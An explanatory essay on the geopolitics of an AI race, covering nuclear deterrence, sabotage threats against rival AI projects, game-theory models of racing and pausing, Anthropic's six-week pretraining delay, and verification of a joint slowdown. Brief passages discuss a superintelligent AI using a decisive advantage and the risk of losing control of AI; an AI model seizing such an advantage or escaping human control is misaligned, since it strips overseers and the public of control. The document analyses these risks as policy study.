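Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, one option under serious discussion was to build up the arsenal and then threaten a nuclear attack. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and could have responded by invading Western Europe. An unprovoked attack on a recent ally would also have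 horrified many Americans. Bostrom allows for this kind of reluctance, and thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage.

Each early atomic bomb took a great deal of scarce material, while an AI developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns and use it to help build the next one. This makes a sudden advantage more plausible with AI than with the bomb, though a lasting one is less plausible because a spy can also copy the model.

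Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history, that American leadership made it possible to limit the spread of the bomb. However, four other countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, but it did not preserve the American monopoly.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

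Nuclear weapons let a weak country threaten a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which is fairly safe from invasion despite having a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. He argues that AGI would not change this. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept almost all of those that survived.

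An attacker that found the weapons would still need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to do their jobs correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. If an attack had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9% reliable and independent of the others, the chance of all of them succeeding would be 37%. For a 99% chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the attacker would still have to trust an estimate based on simulations.

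Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. His co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was.

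A country that feared such an attack could respond. Fearon suggests using more decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and even hiding bombs inside the rival's territory beforehand. A general could also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence could predict the result. AI could help the defender too. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, an expert on nuclear strategy, thinks AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception.

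The opposing worry is that AI could make it affordable to find submarines and intercept missiles. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a large fleet of satellites that use radar to spot submarines' faint wakes and lasers to look up to 200 metres below the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space would stop any missiles that survived the first attack. More accurate weapons could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

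Pimpale bases his case on costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the ratio would reverse. But that would require a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would make the two weapons equally expensive, and the attacker could add cheap decoys.

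The Cold War gives his worry some support. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Some countries would also be in more danger than others. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it would lose its deterrent if they became easy to find, while China and Russia also have missiles on trucks.

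The disagreement is partly about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that if AGI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Fearon's case is more convincing than Pimpale's for a lead of months, because a rival would see the leader launching thousands of satellites and interceptors and have time to respond, but less convincing for a lead of many years.

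Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the first country to reach AGI could gain a lot. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. A country with AGI could therefore win wars in places that its nuclear rivals cared less about. They expect that if China were that country, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Most European countries have no nuclear weapons, so their safety would depend on whether an ally would risk nuclear war for them.

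### The country that uses AI best

Another group of critics thinks that inventing AGI matters less than putting it to use. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them throughout the economy. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this largely to the widespread use of machine tools in the United States and the broad training of ordinary engineers to use them.

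The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

Being first might matter little if another country adopts AGI faster. Suppose one country gets AGI eight months before another but takes 15 years to spread it through its economy at a steady rate, while the second takes ten. The second country would overtake the first in its use of AGI two years after the first country got it.

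Graylin thinks China is already competing in this way. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. These figures measure the products' popularity but not their effect on productivity. Europe could also do well in this contest without building a frontier model, as long as foreign developers kept selling or publishing theirs.

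The diffusion view is strongest if AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use. Unlike electricity, AGI might be able to plan a factory's new layout, write the software and train the staff. Hospitals and armies would still need permission, equipment and trust, so adoption would take time, but perhaps much less than it did with electricity.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A rival that feared domination might attack the leader's AI project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this threat as the basis for a system of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had earlier urged the US government to compete harder with China.

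Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the expected attacks, which could start with hacking the data centres where a rival trains AI and escalate to bombing them or their power supplies. If each country believed the other would do this, neither would gain anything by trying to build superintelligence alone.

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a company. Without an agreed test for AGI, a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one that a company had not announced.

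It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that hacking would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Pimpale warns that sabotage has to come early, because destroying data centres may not remove the leader's advantage once it has trained a sufficiently capable AI.

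The threat would also be unequal. China has far fewer large AI data centres than the United States, so the United States would have fewer sites to attack. Beijing might look for a target that mattered more to American companies. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, fears that China could move against Taiwan, which makes those companies' chips, if it thought they were close to AGI.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that countries would be likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. They want governments to adopt measures that make those threats more stable. Even if they are right, the threat of sabotage would be better at deterring an open bid for domination than at protecting against a secret one.

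### When a few months would be enough

A lead of a few months would be decisive against a nuclear power only if AI went from matching human experts to far surpassing them within that time. The AI would also have to produce a weapon, most likely a way of hacking into the rival's military systems, that worked almost at once and prevented the rival from retaliating with practically any of its nuclear missiles or submarines. The leader's government would then have to trust the weapon enough to use or threaten to use it before its rival stole the model, sabotaged the project or built its own.

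These four conditions are not independent, because an AI that improved fast enough to meet the first would be more likely to meet the others. If they were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be one in 16, but nobody has good evidence that the chances are even.

If the weapon left even one submarine able to fire, the rival could still threaten the leader's cities and might have its own AGI a few months later. A country without nuclear weapons would have no such protection, and a few months of superior hacking and targeting might be enough for the leader to seize disputed territory.

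A government would also need time to take control of the AI, because a private company would probably have built it. If Washington or Beijing spent three months of a six-month lead negotiating with the company and testing what its model could do, the government would have only three months left to use the model.

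## Would slowing down hand first place to a rival?

A pause of a few weeks at one American company would not put China ahead, though it might let another American company take the lead. A year-long pause by every American developer could put China ahead if Chinese developers kept working. The risk of slowing down depends on what the others do, and researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions.

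### Why close races are dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

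A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. Let s be the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, and let e be the enmity between the teams. The follower can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to compete. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, that level is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster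 to 40%.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

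A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, which makes the race safer. The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more. In the first column, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut its safety level by one percentage point. Its chance of winning would rise by half a point, but the extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway cancels the gain. Once teams know where they stand, a weak team learns that it can win only by being reckless, and a leader with a close rival learns that being careful could lose it the race. The last column is an exception, because a leader that knows it is far ahead doesn't need to cut corners.

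AI developers know a lot about each other's released models from public tests. The leader's closest rival is usually another American company, so in this model that company pressures the leader to cut safety more than China does. More competitors also make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0% at the top of the first column rises to 60%.

### When rivals hold back without an agreement

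Teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

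When the companies hold back, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower still goes as fast as it can. A cautious leader may therefore lose its lead, but a follower that catches up then has the same reasons to be careful.

But self-interested companies would accept a high risk of disaster, because they count their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. Suppose racing together would increase both companies' profits by 40% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Holding back is then more profitable only if racing brings a risk of disaster above 20% a year.

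Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. The earlier result that ignorance is safer applies to a single choice, where a team can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In a long contest, each side can also use it to catch the other cheating. Companies and governments can react to each other, so the case for openness is stronger.

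Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to countries. Each of two states can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which is faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. A cost of 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot, their formulas give these results:

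| Outcome | Cost of catastrophe, evenly matched states | Cost of catastrophe, one state 73% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 |

A moderate lead makes it harder to persuade the weaker state to pause, since racing may be its only chance of coming first. But it also makes the stronger state willing to pause alone much sooner, and the weaker state then does best by pausing too. If the lead is very large, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing.

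In this model, each government's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. A government that expected human extinction would rate the harm far above 9 and support a moratorium, while one that regarded loss of control as science fiction would race. A pause can hold only if both governments are worried. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers, who disagree widely.

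*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes the opposite, that every country will cut safety to the minimum. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a country less secure. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper's justification is that defeat is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. But the formula leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both countries, and without that risk they have little reason to hold back.

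### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. This is the main reason for racing, but they argue that it is also the best reason not to race. If a rival's spies could steal the leader's work, the rival would keep pace and the leader would gain little by racing. If they could not, the rival might see force as its only option.

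Rendall and colleagues add other ways a race could lead to war. It could encourage armies to automate decisions, and it could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war believing they would win. The United States could run all these risks and still lose the race. The reply is that the United States starts with better models and far more computing power, and that holding back would not improve its chances of coming first.

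The two sides disagree most about the danger of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing a model for dangerous behaviour is of little use if competition keeps its developer from stopping when the model fails. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Supporters of racing answer that safety research needs powerful models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. That is a good argument about technical research, but some of the dangers also require laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI does much less to speed up. Aschenbrenner argues instead that a healthy lead gives the leader time to spend on safety later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use it that way. Aschenbrenner's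 plan also requires the leader to slow down at some point, so he and the critics disagree mainly about when to do it.

Winning the race is dangerous even if the winner's AI obeys. The few people controlling a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a secret, hurried project would leave little time to prevent one. An American victory might therefore fail to protect democracy, which is the usual reason for wanting the United States to win.

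### What if the other side races anyway?

The strongest argument for racing is that one country's restraint may not prevent any of this. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they should build it. Katzke and Futerman, who give this example, reply that an agreement could reduce the chance that China builds it.

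They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the probability p that the other side also holds back is more than 1/9, or about 11%, because 10p is then greater than 2p + (1 − p).

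Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach less reassuring numbers after weighing the risks of racing and the doubts about a decisive advantage. In their payoff table, a side that races alone gets 3, the same as each side gets if both hold back. Racing therefore gains nothing if the rival is certain to hold back, but it becomes the better choice if there is any doubt that the rival will. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and note that human extinction could be far worse than defeat, which would favour restraint. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's racing encourages the other to start.

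The fear of falling behind also affects ordinary laws. Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments trade lasting protection for a brief advantage when they drop safety rules to keep up. So far deregulation has not been fully mutual, because China still checks chatbots before release. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite these checks, which weakens the claim that the United States must avoid such rules to keep up.

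### What a six-week pause costs

Anthropic provided a small test of this question on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

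*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week pause is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If a leader eight months ahead stopped completely for six weeks, a follower that does all its own research would close the gap by about 1.4 months, or 17% of the lead. The follower would keep that gain after the leader resumed.

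A follower that can only copy also gets closer at first, because it is still copying what the leader did in the eight months before the pause. But eight months after the pause began, it reaches the point where the leader stopped and has nothing new to copy for six weeks, so the lead returns to its original size. A follower that owes half its progress to copying keeps half of what it gained.

| Source of the follower's progress | Lead just after the pause | Lead a year later |
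|---|---|---|
| Its own research | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Half research, half copying | 6.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Copying | 6.6 months | 8 months |

Chinese developers do both, so the middle row is probably the most realistic. An eight-month lead could survive five such pauses even against a fully independent follower. A single pause would shorten a four-month lead, at the low end of the estimates for summer 2026, by about a third.

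Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, however, and OpenAI and Google carried on as before. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 1% of an eight-month lead.

So the delay gives China almost nothing, but it also gives the world very little extra time. Anthropic could lose first place among American companies, because OpenAI and Google are close behind. Whenever a company slows down alone, its competitors get most of the benefit, and the danger arrives almost as soon.

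The delay might still matter as a signal. In a trust dilemma, each side needs evidence that the other is willing to hold back, and moving 100 skilled people away from building better models is more convincing than a speech. But the signal will work only if others respond, and nobody can yet tell whether they will.

### Slowing down together

Some AI industry leaders support a joint slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September call for one, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of leading companies.

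On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that using it would push companies to improve their models by trial and error after pretraining, but he still offered to work with OpenAI. Two rival governments will probably find it even harder to agree on what to limit than these two companies,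 which are based in the same city.

American companies that agree to slow down may also break the law. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a court could treat a joint delay as such an agreement. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the law is clearer, companies have a reason to act alone, even though slowing down alone puts them at the greatest disadvantage.

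Britain wants governments to take the lead. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there could cover all three. But a country could do all these things without slowing its AI development.

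### Could Washington and Beijing check on each other?

An agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman suggest satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that can report how people use them. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to detect because it would need enormous data centres. They add that even imperfect checks could be enough, since both sides would lose so much in a race.

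Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. Even the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site is uncertain, and inspectors would also need to know whether its chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Chips in unknown locations are a bigger problem. If someone gathered the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and ran them at 40% of full speed, in about six weeks they could do as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. These chips have many owners and are scattered around the country, but a treaty would still have to account for them. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so counting chips would work only for a time.

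Inspections inside the laboratories would reveal more, but governments and companies have reasons to refuse them. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Inspections could similarly expose AI companies' commercial secrets. Anthropic let METR study its research but kept much of the evidence out of the published report, and it would be unlikely to show Chinese inspectors more.

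American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not provide for inspections or limit the training of AI models.

A joint slowdown would require much more of both governments, and both dismissed Amodei's call for one in September 2026. Beijing has reason to distrust a proposal that would freeze the race while American companies are ahead. China might more easily accept a limit that applied only above a certain capability level, since American companies would reach that level first.

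Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share ways of keeping AI under control, because no government gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some AI safety methods would be harder to share, because they also make models more useful, so sharing them would help a rival catch up.
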